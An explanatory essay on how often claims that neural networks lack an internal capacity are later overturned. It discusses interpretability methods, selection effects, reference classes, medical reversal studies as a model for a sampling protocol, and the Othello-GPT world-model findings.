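# How often are claims that a neural network lacks a capacity overturned? Base rates and selection effects

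## What is a negative capacity claim, and what is its track record used to argue?

A negative capacity claim is a claim that a neural network, or a kind of neural network, lacks a stated internal capacity, representation or mechanism. Two examples are "language models have no model of the world" and "this network does not plan ahead". Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have made such claims since the 1960s, and in recent years most have been about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these networks to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and much of the dispute is about what else a network has to learn in order to do that well.

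Evidence later emerged against some of these claims. A network trained only on lists of Othello moves turned out to keep track of the board, and a language model turned out to pick its rhymes before writing the lines that led up to them. New evidence counts as a reversal if it contradicts the claim within its scope, which is the set of systems the claim covers. That may be one model, a family of models, an architecture, or every possible language model. Proof that some 2025 model plans would refute "no language model can plan" but would not affect "GPT-2 does not plan".

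### How researchers look inside a network

When a network processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer computes new lists from the previous ones, until the network produces a prediction. These intermediate numbers are the network's internal activity. Anyone who has the model's files can print every number, but the numbers have no labels, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent.

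The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the model's internal activity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers if the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She runs the model on thousands of labelled sentences, records the activity, trains the classifier to predict the label from the activity alone, and tests it on new sentences. If it beats chance, the activity contains the information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, also warn that an overly expressive probe can find structure that isn't in the model, because the probe itself supplies it.

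A probe can only find what somebody thought to look for, a limit that a sparse autoencoder avoids. It is a second network that learns to approximate each snapshot of the first network's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Because so few patterns can be active at once, each tends to correspond to something a person can recognise, and researchers name it by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known example, a pattern that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and even on pictures of it, and it reached its strongest activity only when the bridge appeared in the input.

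So far this evidence is only correlational. To find out whether the pattern affects the model's output, the Anthropic team used a causal intervention, changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the output changed as predicted. They held the bridge pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was. Its usual answer was that it had none, but during the intervention it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

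Any of these tests can produce a null result, meaning that it fails to find the capacity. A null result is stronger evidence of absence when the test has higher sensitivity, which is the probability that it finds the capacity when the capacity is present. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has some capacity, and her test never gives a false positive. If the test's sensitivity is 90 per cent, a null result lowers that probability to about 9 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.55). If the sensitivity is 20 per cent, a null result lowers it only to about 44 per cent (0.40 divided by 0.90).

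The sensitivity of interpretability tools is often unknown. The researcher may have probed the wrong layer or used sentences that gave the model no occasion to use the capacity, and a sparse autoencoder may have no feature for it. Careful wording helps by keeping the claim narrow. The title *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models (2026)* states a null result and its scope, which is a much smaller claim than "small language models are not sentient".

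### Four grounds for saying that something is missing

The ground of a negative capacity claim is the basis its author gives for it. The four main kinds of ground fail in different ways.

Many claims that a system lacks a capacity are inferred from its training or architecture. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the etiological strategy, because it appeals to causal history. Their main example is the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender and co-authors, which holds that a language model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Futrell and Mahowald lay out a similar argument from linguistics in four steps: language is a formal system that generates sentences from structured representations; language models are statistical models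 of surface strings, like the simple word-counting models of the 1950s; Chomsky showed in 1957 that surface statistics cannot characterise language in that sense; therefore language models do not model language. They accept much of this but deny that the conclusion follows. Children learn language from sound, yet nobody infers that they can represent only sound, because what a learner builds can differ from the training signal it receives. Grzankowski and colleagues add that anyone making such a claim has to prove a negative, for example that the model is *not* modelling the reader's state of mind, and the training history alone rarely proves it.

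A theorem gives a negative capacity claim much stronger support. In the late 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer perceptron, an early, very simple neural network, cannot compute "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Such a perceptron multiplies its inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and answers "true" when the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. To answer "false" when both inputs are 0, it needs *t* ≥ 0. To answer "true" when just one input is 1, it needs *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*, which is at least *t*. But to answer "false" when both inputs are 1, it needs *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*. No weights meet all these conditions. The theorem still holds, but it does not cover networks with more layers. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that people always knew extra layers could in principle overcome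 the limit, but lacked a practical way to train them. A negative capacity claim based on a theorem goes wrong when somebody applies the theorem beyond its scope.

Behavioural failure is probably the most familiar ground for claiming that a model lacks a capacity. As Grzankowski and colleagues describe the reasoning, a model with the capacity should succeed on every type of task for which the capacity suffices, so failure on one should lower our confidence that the model has it. But failures can have other causes. Language models used to be bad at counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", in good part because a model may receive the word as three chunks ("str", "aw", "berry") rather than as individual letters. Linguists distinguish competence, what a system has the internal means to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion.

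In a more elaborate case, researchers at Apple reported in June 2025 that language models' accuracy on four kinds of puzzle fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, and suggested that the models face fundamental barriers to "generalizable reasoning". LawrenceC (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), reran part of the work and found more mundane explanations. One puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people over a river, has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat that the Apple team specified. Another, the Tower of Hanoi, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, so 15 disks take 32,767 moves, more than any of the models could fit in its output. At much smaller sizes, the model LawrenceC tested was already giving the correct general algorithm instead of listing every move.

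The last ground is a failed search of the network's internals. For example, researchers might train probes for a property on every layer, find that none beat chance, and conclude that the model does not represent it. This is the only one of the four grounds that involves examining where the capacity would be, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to detect the capacity if it were there.

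### The argument from the record

What should a reader make of the next such claim? A tempting answer is to look at how the earlier ones fared. No published text seems to set this argument out in full, but a reconstruction is easy enough:

1. In the past, researchers and philosophers claimed that neural networks lacked various inner capacities, and later evidence often overturned those claims.
2. Present claims of absence rest on similar grounds.
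3. So present claims of absence deserve little trust.

LawrenceC comes nearest to the reconstructed argument. He calls the Apple paper the latest entry in "60 years of claims about neural networks' fundamental limitations", lists examples from Minsky and Papert to the stochastic parrots, gives the standard reply to several of them, and advises readers to temper their expectations before they reach the paper's content. Near the end he explicitly appeals to "the track record". But his post still falls some way short of the reconstructed argument, because he also judges the paper on its merits and names three limits of language models that might turn out to be real. His list also mixes claims about what networks can learn or compute with claims about what they have inside.

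Others make similar arguments that don't depend on how often such claims have been overturned. Futrell and Mahowald attack what they call the As Good As It Gets Assumption, the habit of treating a present limitation as permanent. Their historical example is Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 critique of an early network that learned English past tenses. Much of the critique targeted the odd sound units that the network used as input, as though the whole approach depended on them, and later researchers just dropped those units. Futrell and Mahowald are warning against generalizing from one model to all models, which implies nothing about how often claims of absence are wrong. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes networks as existence proofs, because a single network that learns grammar from text alone undermines the claim that nothing could. This argument applies to one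 claim at a time, so it gives no reason to doubt a claim about something else. Beckmann and Queloz rely on direct evidence about a particular question, saying that findings from inside the models make the picture of mere imitation "increasingly untenable".

Sceptics instead see the same weakness recurring in each new generation of networks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in the 1990s and 2000s that networks of a certain simple design could not learn important parts of language. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that the Apple result strengthens his critique, and that even the newest "reasoning" models fail to reason reliably beyond the kind of material they trained on.

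*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) gives a more specific example of a failure that has persisted. Children learning English say "feeled" for "felt", and such errors make up 5 to 10 per cent of what they produce in the studies it cites. The opposite error, "wang" for "winged" on the model of "sang", accounts for about 0.2 per cent. The paper argues that networks have failed to reproduce this imbalance for forty years, even as their raw accuracy improved enormously, and it takes this as a sign of a fundamental problem. It allows that an architecture nobody has yet invented might do better. The paper also objects to Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman's rule of thumb that a network's success is informative, because it proves the thing possible, while its failure is not, because the next network may do better. It argues that successes are ambiguous too, because a network can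 pass a test by a shortcut. For example, image classifiers that seemed to detect skin cancer had learned to detect the rulers and surgical ink in the photographs. I think this is a good objection, and it applies directly to the track record, since a claim overturned only because a network passed a test may have been overturned by mistake.

The sceptical paper *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) grants that the "devastating" criticisms of the perceptron vanished once better models arrived. It argues instead from the networks' success: because they do well on programming languages as well as human ones, their performance can tell us nothing specifically about human language. No future achievement could overturn that argument, but it is no longer a claim that the networks lack a capacity. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) complains of in-principle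 claims that no evidence could disconfirm. Such claims are awkward for the argument from the track record because they cannot be tested, so it is unclear how to count them.

Optimistic claims about neural networks have a poor track record too. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recounts that in 1958 the New York Times reported the US Navy's expectation that the perceptron would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. If a poor track record is a reason to distrust people who say that networks lack some capacity, it is presumably also a reason to distrust people who say that networks have it or soon will.

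### The selection objection

The most damaging reply to the argument from the record is that the famous reversals are real but may have become famous because they were reversals. This reply relies on the ideas of a base rate and a selection effect. A base rate is the share of all cases in which something happens. If an airline carries 1,000 suitcases and loses 6, the base rate of loss is 0.6 per cent. Now suppose someone estimates that rate from stories told at dinner. All 6 passengers who lost a bag tell their stories, but perhaps only 2 of the other 994 mention that their bag arrived. Six of the eight stories are about lost bags, which suggests a loss rate of 75 per cent. The stories are all true, but the estimate is wrong because of a selection effect, meaning that whether a case came to notice depended on how it turned out.

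Applied to claims about neural networks, the objection goes like this:

1. People know of the reversals because they were striking: somebody said that a network could not have a thing, and somebody else opened the network up and found it.
2. A claim that survived its test, or that nobody ever tested, makes a poor story, and few people remember it.
3. So the number of known reversals says little about the share of all such claims that were reversed.

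That share is the overturn rate, and the word "often" in the argument from the record depends on it. Twelve reversals out of 15 claims would be a rate of 80 per cent and a good reason for suspicion, while twelve out of 400 would be 3 per cent. A list of reversals is not enough to work out the rate without the total number of claims. LawrenceC's examples are such a list, and LawrenceC acknowledges that they came "off the top of my head".

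The objection leaves us without an estimate of the overturn rate. It does not show that the rate is low, because some of the forgotten claims may well be false but unchecked. Anyone who wants to argue from the record therefore has to find the missing claims and decide which are similar enough to the new one to count.

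## How should the list of claims be drawn up?

Suppose a research group searches a language model's activity for an internal estimate of how reliable its answers are, finds none, and announces that the model has no such estimate. Anyone who wants to judge this claim by the track record of similar claims has to decide which past claims count as similar. They could be claims about language models, claims about a single model, claims that rest on a failed search, or claims from 2026. The overturn rate might be 60 per cent in one of these sets and 10 per cent in another.

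### The reference class problem

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the rate for a new case. Every case belongs to many such sets, and their rates can differ. The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but an English person with tuberculosis would reach opposite conclusions about living there depending on which one they used.

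Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide anyone. Philosophers have usually treated it as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. But it also affects subjectivism, the view that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief. A subjectivist who allows any consistent set of beliefs can't advise anyone on what to expect, and one who requires beliefs to match known frequencies has to specify which frequencies, which is the same problem.

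Hájek argues that Smith has no single probability of benefiting from Madeira. Smith has one probability given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and the two don't conflict. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which probability Smith should act on. Similarly, a claim about a neural network has one probability of reversal given that it concerns a language model and another given that it rests on a failed search, and someone still has to choose which to use.

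Hans Reichenbach's rule of thumb was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrow classes of claims about networks contain few cases. If one of three claims in a class was overturned, the rate is 33 per cent, and adding one more overturned claim raises it to 50. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class for someone who makes very many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. A record of a few dozen or a few hundred claims is probably too small to benefit much. It is more sensible to record the features of each claim that might affect its chances of being overturned, and calculate rates for several classes from the same data, than to build one class into the list.

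### Counting from claims and counting from tests

Medical researchers have compiled records of this kind for two decades, and their designs carry over fairly directly. In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005), John Ioannidis examined how often influential claims that a treatment works are later contradicted or found to be exaggerated. He drew his cases from all 115 articles that had been published between 1990 and 2003 in three leading general medical journals or a group of specialist ones and had collected more than 1,000 citations. This sampling frame included articles whether or not their claims had later failed. He excluded 66 that were not original studies of a treatment or preventive measure, such as reviews and editorials. Of the remaining 49, 45 claimed that the treatment worked.

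For each article he then searched for other research on the same question. If the original was a randomized trial, he considered other randomized trials with at least 30 per cent as many patients. If it was not randomized, he accepted a later randomized trial of any size. Subsequent research contradicted 7 of the 45 claims (16 per cent), showed that another 7 had overstated the benefit, and replicated 20. The remaining 11 went largely unchallenged.

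This small table of results yields several rates. Leaving out the 11 unchallenged claims raises the share contradicted from 16 to 21 per cent. Counting overstatement as failure gives 31 per cent of all 45 claims, or 41 per cent of the 34 that were challenged. The 31 per cent figure also illustrates Hájek's point. Later work contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 non-randomized studies (83 per cent) but only 9 of the 39 randomized trials (23 per cent), so the pooled rate is a poor guide to either kind. For claims about networks, the nearest equivalent to study design is the ground for the claim, and a list that mixes theorems with arguments from training could produce an average that fits neither.

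To check whether fame made a difference, Ioannidis also matched each of the 49 articles with a less cited one from the same journal, year and type of design. Of the 38 matched articles with a positive finding, later research contradicted 2, or 5 per cent. The difference from the 16 per cent for the highly cited articles could be chance in samples this small, but the comparison takes little work, and a list of claims about networks should include a similar one. Without it, nobody can tell whether the list's rate of overturned claims applies to claims in general or only to the ones that people argue about.

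Vinay Prasad and colleagues started from tests rather than from claims. *A decade of reversal* (2013) covers all 2,044 original articles that the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested a practice that doctors had already adopted. In 146 of the 363 (40 per cent), the practice turned out no better than a lesser therapy, which the researchers call a medical reversal. Another 138 (38 per cent) reaffirmed the practice, and the other 79 were inconclusive. *When Research Evidence is Misleading* (Huded, Rosno and Prasad, 2013) reports an earlier count, for 2009 alone, of 16 reversals in 35 articles (46 per cent).

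The reversal rate for established practices is two and a half times the rate for famous trials, but the two rates have different denominators, so it doesn't follow that the practices fail that much more often. Ioannidis followed claims forward in time, so a claim that nobody retested stayed in his denominator. *A decade of reversal* counts a practice only if someone tested it and a leading journal published the result. Researchers have most reason to test the practices they doubt, and editors may prefer surprising results. The 40 per cent is therefore a rate among practices that reached a prominent test, and the rate among practices generally could be much higher or lower. The choice of articles also changes the figure, since the same 146 reversals are 11 per cent of the articles about a medical practice and 7 per cent of everything the journal published.

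The rate also depends on which journals are searched. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* uses nearly the same definition and finds 396 reversals, which is 13 per cent of 3,017 randomized trials, or 24 per cent excluding the 1,373 trials of novel practices. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practice, or 13 per cent. As a useful precaution, both studies compared each apparent reversal with systematic reviews of the wider evidence and removed those where a review supported the practice. This removed 19 of 415 candidates in the first study and 4 of 68 in the second.

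It is better to collect the claims first, as Ioannidis did, by a rule that ignores what happened to them later, and only then look for tests. The neural-network counterpart of Prasad's frame would instead start from interpretability papers that test a claim of absence. These papers are easy to find because they usually state the claim in the introduction, but collecting them would introduce the same selection effect as a list of famous reversals, since a team that looks for a capacity and doesn't find it may never mention the claim or never publish.

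### Where to find the claims

Citation counts were a workable starting point in medicine because a clinical trial has one main claim, stated in a standard place. There is no index of claims that a neural network lacks a capacity, and they are scattered through conference papers, philosophy journals, books and blog posts, often as a single sentence in an argument about something else.

The closest thing to a ready-made sampling frame is *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the limitations of large language models. It started with 245,835 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, the great majority from a preprint server and the rest from leading conferences on language processing and machine learning. Of these, 64,110 had at least one of 90 keywords in their title or abstract. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, then rated how far each of those abstracts discussed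 limitations, from 0 (no mention of language models) to 5 (entirely about their limitations). Keeping only the papers rated 3 or more left 14,648.

To check the ratings, four people rated 445 of the abstracts by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.27 in the first round, but rose to 0.57 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. Weighted kappa, which treats 3 versus 4 as a smaller disagreement than 0 versus 5, rose from 0.62 to 0.75. Llama's weighted agreement with the human ratings was 0.74, so it did about as well on this task as another person. The low first-round score suggests that coders working on a similar list can disagree badly even when they have just read the same instructions.

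This frame is attractive because it selects papers by the words in their abstracts, so what later happened to their claims could not affect which papers were included. Coders could read a random sample of 1,000 of the 14,648 papers. If, say, three in a hundred contained a negative capacity claim, that would yield about 30 papers with such claims. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* describes a precedent in the social sciences, in which a team sampled claims from 3,900 papers in 62 journals before checking them.

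Most of the 14,648 papers would drop out, though, because they study models' behaviour rather than their internal workings. Among the preprints, one of the survey's two sorting methods assigned 17 per cent to social bias, 16 per cent to security risks and 11 per cent to reasoning. Other groups cover invented facts, long documents and the cost of computing. Behaviour is easier to study, since anyone can type questions into a chatbot and count the wrong answers, whereas studying its internal activity takes access to the model's files, which several of the largest developers do not release. The survey also uses "limitation" to mean anything that makes a model less useful, including high running costs.

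Coders therefore need a second filter, applied to individual sentences. The list should include "Models make errors in long additions because they do not represent the carried digit", which denies that something exists inside the models, but not "Models make errors in long additions", which only reports behaviour. Coders would also have to check that the paper itself makes the claim, since abstracts often mention a supposed weakness in passing to motivate a new method.

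The distinction can be subtle. One of the survey's examples, the 2023 paper *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, does concern internals. It reports that methods for measuring whether a model believes a statement fail to generalize in basic ways. This conclusion is about the methods, and the paper explicitly allows that models may have beliefs that these methods would miss. A hasty coder might still enter it as "language models have no beliefs". The survey's agreement scores concern a much coarser judgement, so coders applying the new filter would need to measure their own agreement.

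The frame also has gaps. It begins in 2022, so it misses the perceptron debate, the 1988 critique of the past-tense network and the "stochastic parrots" paper of 2021, and it ends before Apple's puzzle study of June 2025. It leaves out workshops, where much interpretability research first appears. The survey relied on abstracts, so it would also miss denials that appear only in the body of a paper, and Kostikova and colleagues warn that it may undercount limitations described in unusual terms. Philosophers' claims are especially likely to be missed. A compiler could fill the gaps by sampling philosophy and cognitive science journals under the same rule. Famous claims from outside the sample are also worth recording, but in a separate list with its own rate, because including them in the sample would bring back the selection effect that sampling was meant to remove.

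### What counts as one claim

Once the texts are collected, someone has to decide where one claim ends and another begins, and that decision can greatly change the count. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the slogan "language models are stochastic parrots" covers at least seven claims, and gives a verdict on each.

| Version | What the model supposedly lacks | Verdict in the post |
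|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Internal states beyond statistics about which token follows which | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Competence that survives unfamiliar conditions | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | The right kind of internal process for reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | The ability to revise beliefs after training | Dead |
| Teleological | Goals of its own | Ill |
| Social normative | The standing of someone answerable for what they say | Unkillable |
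| Spiritual | A non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Unkillable |

If the list includes the slogan once, it counts as disputed and adds no reversals. If the list includes its seven versions separately and "dead" means overturned, it adds two reversals in seven claims, or 29 per cent. Including the two versions marked "ill or dead" makes that four in seven, or 57 per cent. The last two versions could arguably be removed, because other people grant social standing, so it is not an inner capacity, and because, according to the post, no demonstration could affect the spiritual version. The rate for the remaining five claims is 40 per cent, or 80 per cent if "ill or dead" counts as overturned. All of these figures come from one slogan and one set of verdicts.

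The verdicts shouldn't go on the list, because their author is arguing a position and applied no written criteria. The seven versions are also partly reconstructions, and it is doubtful that the 2021 paper asserts all of them. The post takes the paper's definition of a stochastic parrot to describe a Markov chain, a model that picks each token by looking up what usually follows the last few. Yet the paper treats the move from word-counting models to modern networks as a big step. A good safeguard is to list a claim only with a published sentence, its writer's name and its date. The Markov-chain version might still qualify, since the post quotes a 2025 book by Bender and Alex Hanna that calls language models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". It would then be listed as a claim from 2025, and coders would have to decide whether the phrase denies that the models have internal states.

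Repetition causes the opposite problem. If fifty papers assert that language models cannot plan and one experiment contradicts them all, the list could show fifty reversals or one. The 7 contradicted studies in Ioannidis's sample of 45 medical studies concern only 4 questions, because 3 of them recommended vitamin E for the heart and 2 recommended hormone therapy. Grouping all 45 studies in the same way leaves about 33 questions, depending on how finely one divides the heart trials, and lowers the rate of contradiction from 16 per cent (7 of 45) to about 12 per cent (4 of 33). The rate falls only a little because the successful studies overlapped as well, with six of them on lowering cholesterol. Grouping only the failures, or only the successes, would distort the rate.

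In the social sciences, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers, and 55 per cent of the claims replicated. The figure was 49 per cent when each paper carried equal weight. The first figure describes a typical claim and the second a typical paper, so neither is the true rate.

A workable entry is one denied capacity, for one set of systems, in one text. Compilers can then group entries that deny the same capacity to the same systems, and publish the share overturned both by entry and by group. They have to set the rules for splitting and grouping claims before they look up any outcomes. Otherwise, someone who knows which versions of the "stochastic parrot" slogan have been overturned could count each as a separate reversal, while an opponent could count the whole slogan as one claim still in dispute.

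### What to record, and in what order

Each entry should record the claim's scope, basis and date alongside the quotation. Scope is the hardest to record, because authors often test one system and draw conclusions about another. A coder should therefore note both the model tested and the class of models the conclusion covers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, is a useful template and possibly a second sampling frame. It examines how far the systems in published evaluations lag behind the best available ones, and whether papers specify how those systems were set up. Its coders record what an abstract claims without judging whether the claim is correct, which they leave to replication.

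One reasonable rule is that a present-tense statement about "language models" covers only the models that existed when the author made it, unless the author writes "in principle", "can never" or something equally sweeping. Under this rule, a model from 2026 cannot overturn a present-tense claim from 2021, although it can overturn a claim about every possible language model. Because sweeping claims are much easier to refute, a list full of them would tend to have a high overturn rate even if the evidence behind them was no worse than usual.

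The list should give the date of each claim and the date the search for later evidence ended, so that readers can compare claims of similar age. Older claims have had more time to be overturned. Among the randomized trials that Ioannidis studied, later research had contradicted or weakened 8 of the 23 from 1990 to 1995, but only 1 of the 16 from later years. The newer trials may have been better, or their refutations may not have appeared yet. The same uncertainty applies to the claims about networks, most of which are only a few years old.

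The outcome is recorded last, using criteria that have to be written down beforehand. The criteria below sort claims into the four categories this kind of record needs. "Adequate" here means, roughly, that the test had high sensitivity.

| Outcome | What the coders must find |
|---|---|
| Overturned | An adequate test shows the capacity in a system within the claim's scope, and no comparable test of that system contradicts it |
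| Held | At least one adequate test could have refuted the claim, and none did |
| Disputed | Adequate tests conflict, or specialists disagree in print over whether the finding amounts to the capacity that the claim denied |
| Untested | No adequate test of any system within the scope |

The coders also need a rule for findings that only partly contradict a claim. Ioannidis classed an effect as overstated when a later estimate of the main benefit was half the original or less. For claims about missing capacities, the coders can usually decide from the recorded sentence. A crude and patchy representation of space contradicts the claim that a model has none, but not the claim that it has no reliable one. The coders should also note how much of the claim's scope the tests covered, because three null results on small models are weak support for a claim about all models.

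The social science replications show how much the criteria can matter. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* applied thirteen methods of deciding whether a replication had succeeded, and the success rates ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. Anyone free to choose a method after seeing the results could have reported either figure.

The compilers would publish their rules before drawing the sample. One group of coders would extract the claims from the original texts without looking at later literature. A different group would search for tests, using the same databases and the same amount of effort for every claim, since searching harder for tests of famous claims would turn up more refutations of them. Two people would independently assign each outcome. Ioannidis had a second investigator classify his studies and got a weighted kappa of 0.92, although he did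 all the searching alone. The three-journal review of medical reversals had two readers for every article, a third to settle disagreements, and four physicians to check the final list.

Nobody can keep the coders entirely ignorant of the outcomes, because a person qualified to judge whether a paper denies that networks have world models has almost certainly heard about the Othello network. The compilers can ask coders to mark the claims whose outcomes they already knew, and calculate the rate with and without those claims. They can also publish every quotation and verdict, as the three-journal review did with its 396 reversals, so that a reader who disagrees with a classification can change it and see how the total changes.

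## Which claims of absence have been overturned?

Four reversals have enough published detail to examine closely. They concern a network that learned a board game, a chatbot's rhymes, probes for true and false sentences, and how language models track word order. All four are well known, so under the rules above they would go on the separate list of famous claims and can't be used to calculate an overturn rate. But we can identify what kind of claim was overturned in each case, and how much of it was overturned.

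### Surface statistics and the Othello network

Several writers have argued that a network trained to predict sequences learns only "surface statistics", which *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes as a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process behind the sequences. The paper cites a philosophical argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) and a mathematical one by William Merrill and co-authors (2021) for the view that such training is inherently limiting. The "stochastic parrots" paper's denial of "any model of the world" is a similar claim. These claims are based on how networks are trained, so they can be made without examining a network's internals.

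To test it, Li and colleagues needed a small world whose state they could check, so they chose the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can recolour much of the board, and the legality of the next move depends on those colours. A written record of the game lists only the squares played, such as C5 or F4, without the colours of the discs.

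The team trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves and did not give it the rules or any picture of the board. On new games, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorized games could not explain this, because when the team removed every game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained the network again, its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses this result to argue against the idea that the network works like a look-up table, since such a table would have no entries for a quarter of the possible games.

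Legal play might still come from some shortcut, so Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white from the network's activity. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of that activity, got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent it got wrong on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer got 1.7 per cent wrong at the network's best layer. An expressive probe can supply structure that the network lacks, but this one got about 26 per cent wrong on the untrained network, so the probe alone could not explain the low error on the trained one.

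The researchers then adjusted the network's activity until the probe's reading of one disc changed colour, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its preferred moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, against 2.68 when they left the activity alone. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the network averaged 0.06 mistakes, against 2.59 without the adjustment. The second result is more impressive because the training data could not have paired those boards with moves.

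#### The missing linear code

When their linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This small claim of absence, based on a search of the internals, was overturned in less than a year. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network and changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", meaning the colour of the player about to move and the colour of the opponent. Linear probes had been right about 75 per cent of the time with the old labels, and passed 99 per cent in the later layers with the new ones.

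The labels mattered so much because a disc's colour depends on both who owns it and whose turn it is. Black moves on odd-numbered turns, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. This is exclusive-or again, the function that Minsky and Papert proved a single-layer perceptron cannot compute, and a linear probe is in effect a single-layer perceptron. If the network stores ownership and whose turn it is as separate linear quantities, a linear probe can't combine them into colour, but a probe with one more layer can. The 75 per cent figure also fits this explanation. Over a whole game roughly half the squares are filled, so a probe that could tell filled squares from empty ones but had to guess each disc's colour would be right about three times in four.

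Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses this code. Adding a single "mine" or "yours" vector to the network's activity changed its moves as reliably as the more laborious intervention had. The network made an average of 0.10 mistakes per position with the added vector, compared with 2.72 when its activity was left unchanged.

They say that their results do not contradict the earlier paper, which is right in a narrow sense, because nobody has found a linear code for black and white. But Li and colleagues had also made the more general claim that any representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form", which was wrong. Whether this counts as a reversal therefore depends on which claim a coder records. The error was easy to make, because people normally describe an Othello board in terms of black and white discs and had no particular reason to suspect that the network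 would represent it differently.

#### How well the Othello result has aged

Later work has mostly strengthened the finding but also complicated it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that "mine" and "yours" probes succeed even on a single-layer version of the network. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. A cruder rule may be enough by then, because most of the remaining empty squares are legal. Altering the network's internal board still changed its moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

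Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe the machinery neuron by neuron. Short rules about the board described 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in layer 5 well. They then switched off the neurons associated with one way for a square to become legal. Excluding squares near the centre, where the method worked poorly, the move's probability fell to less than 1 per cent of its former value in 7.7 per cent of positions where the square was legal in that way, and in only 0.8 per cent of positions where it was legal for a different reason. This difference supports the rules, but in most positions the network still gave the move an appreciable probability. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms they missed.

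*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven types of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time, and their internal representations of the game closely matched one another. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than that of the earlier studies. They also asked the models for two moves in a row. Error rates ranged from 2.8 to 6.2 per cent, compared with the less than about 0.2 per cent expected if the second move were as easy as the first. For models trained on the smaller collection of real championship games, they ranged from about 22 to 37 per cent. Evidently, a model can track the current board well and still be noticeably worse at working out the next one.

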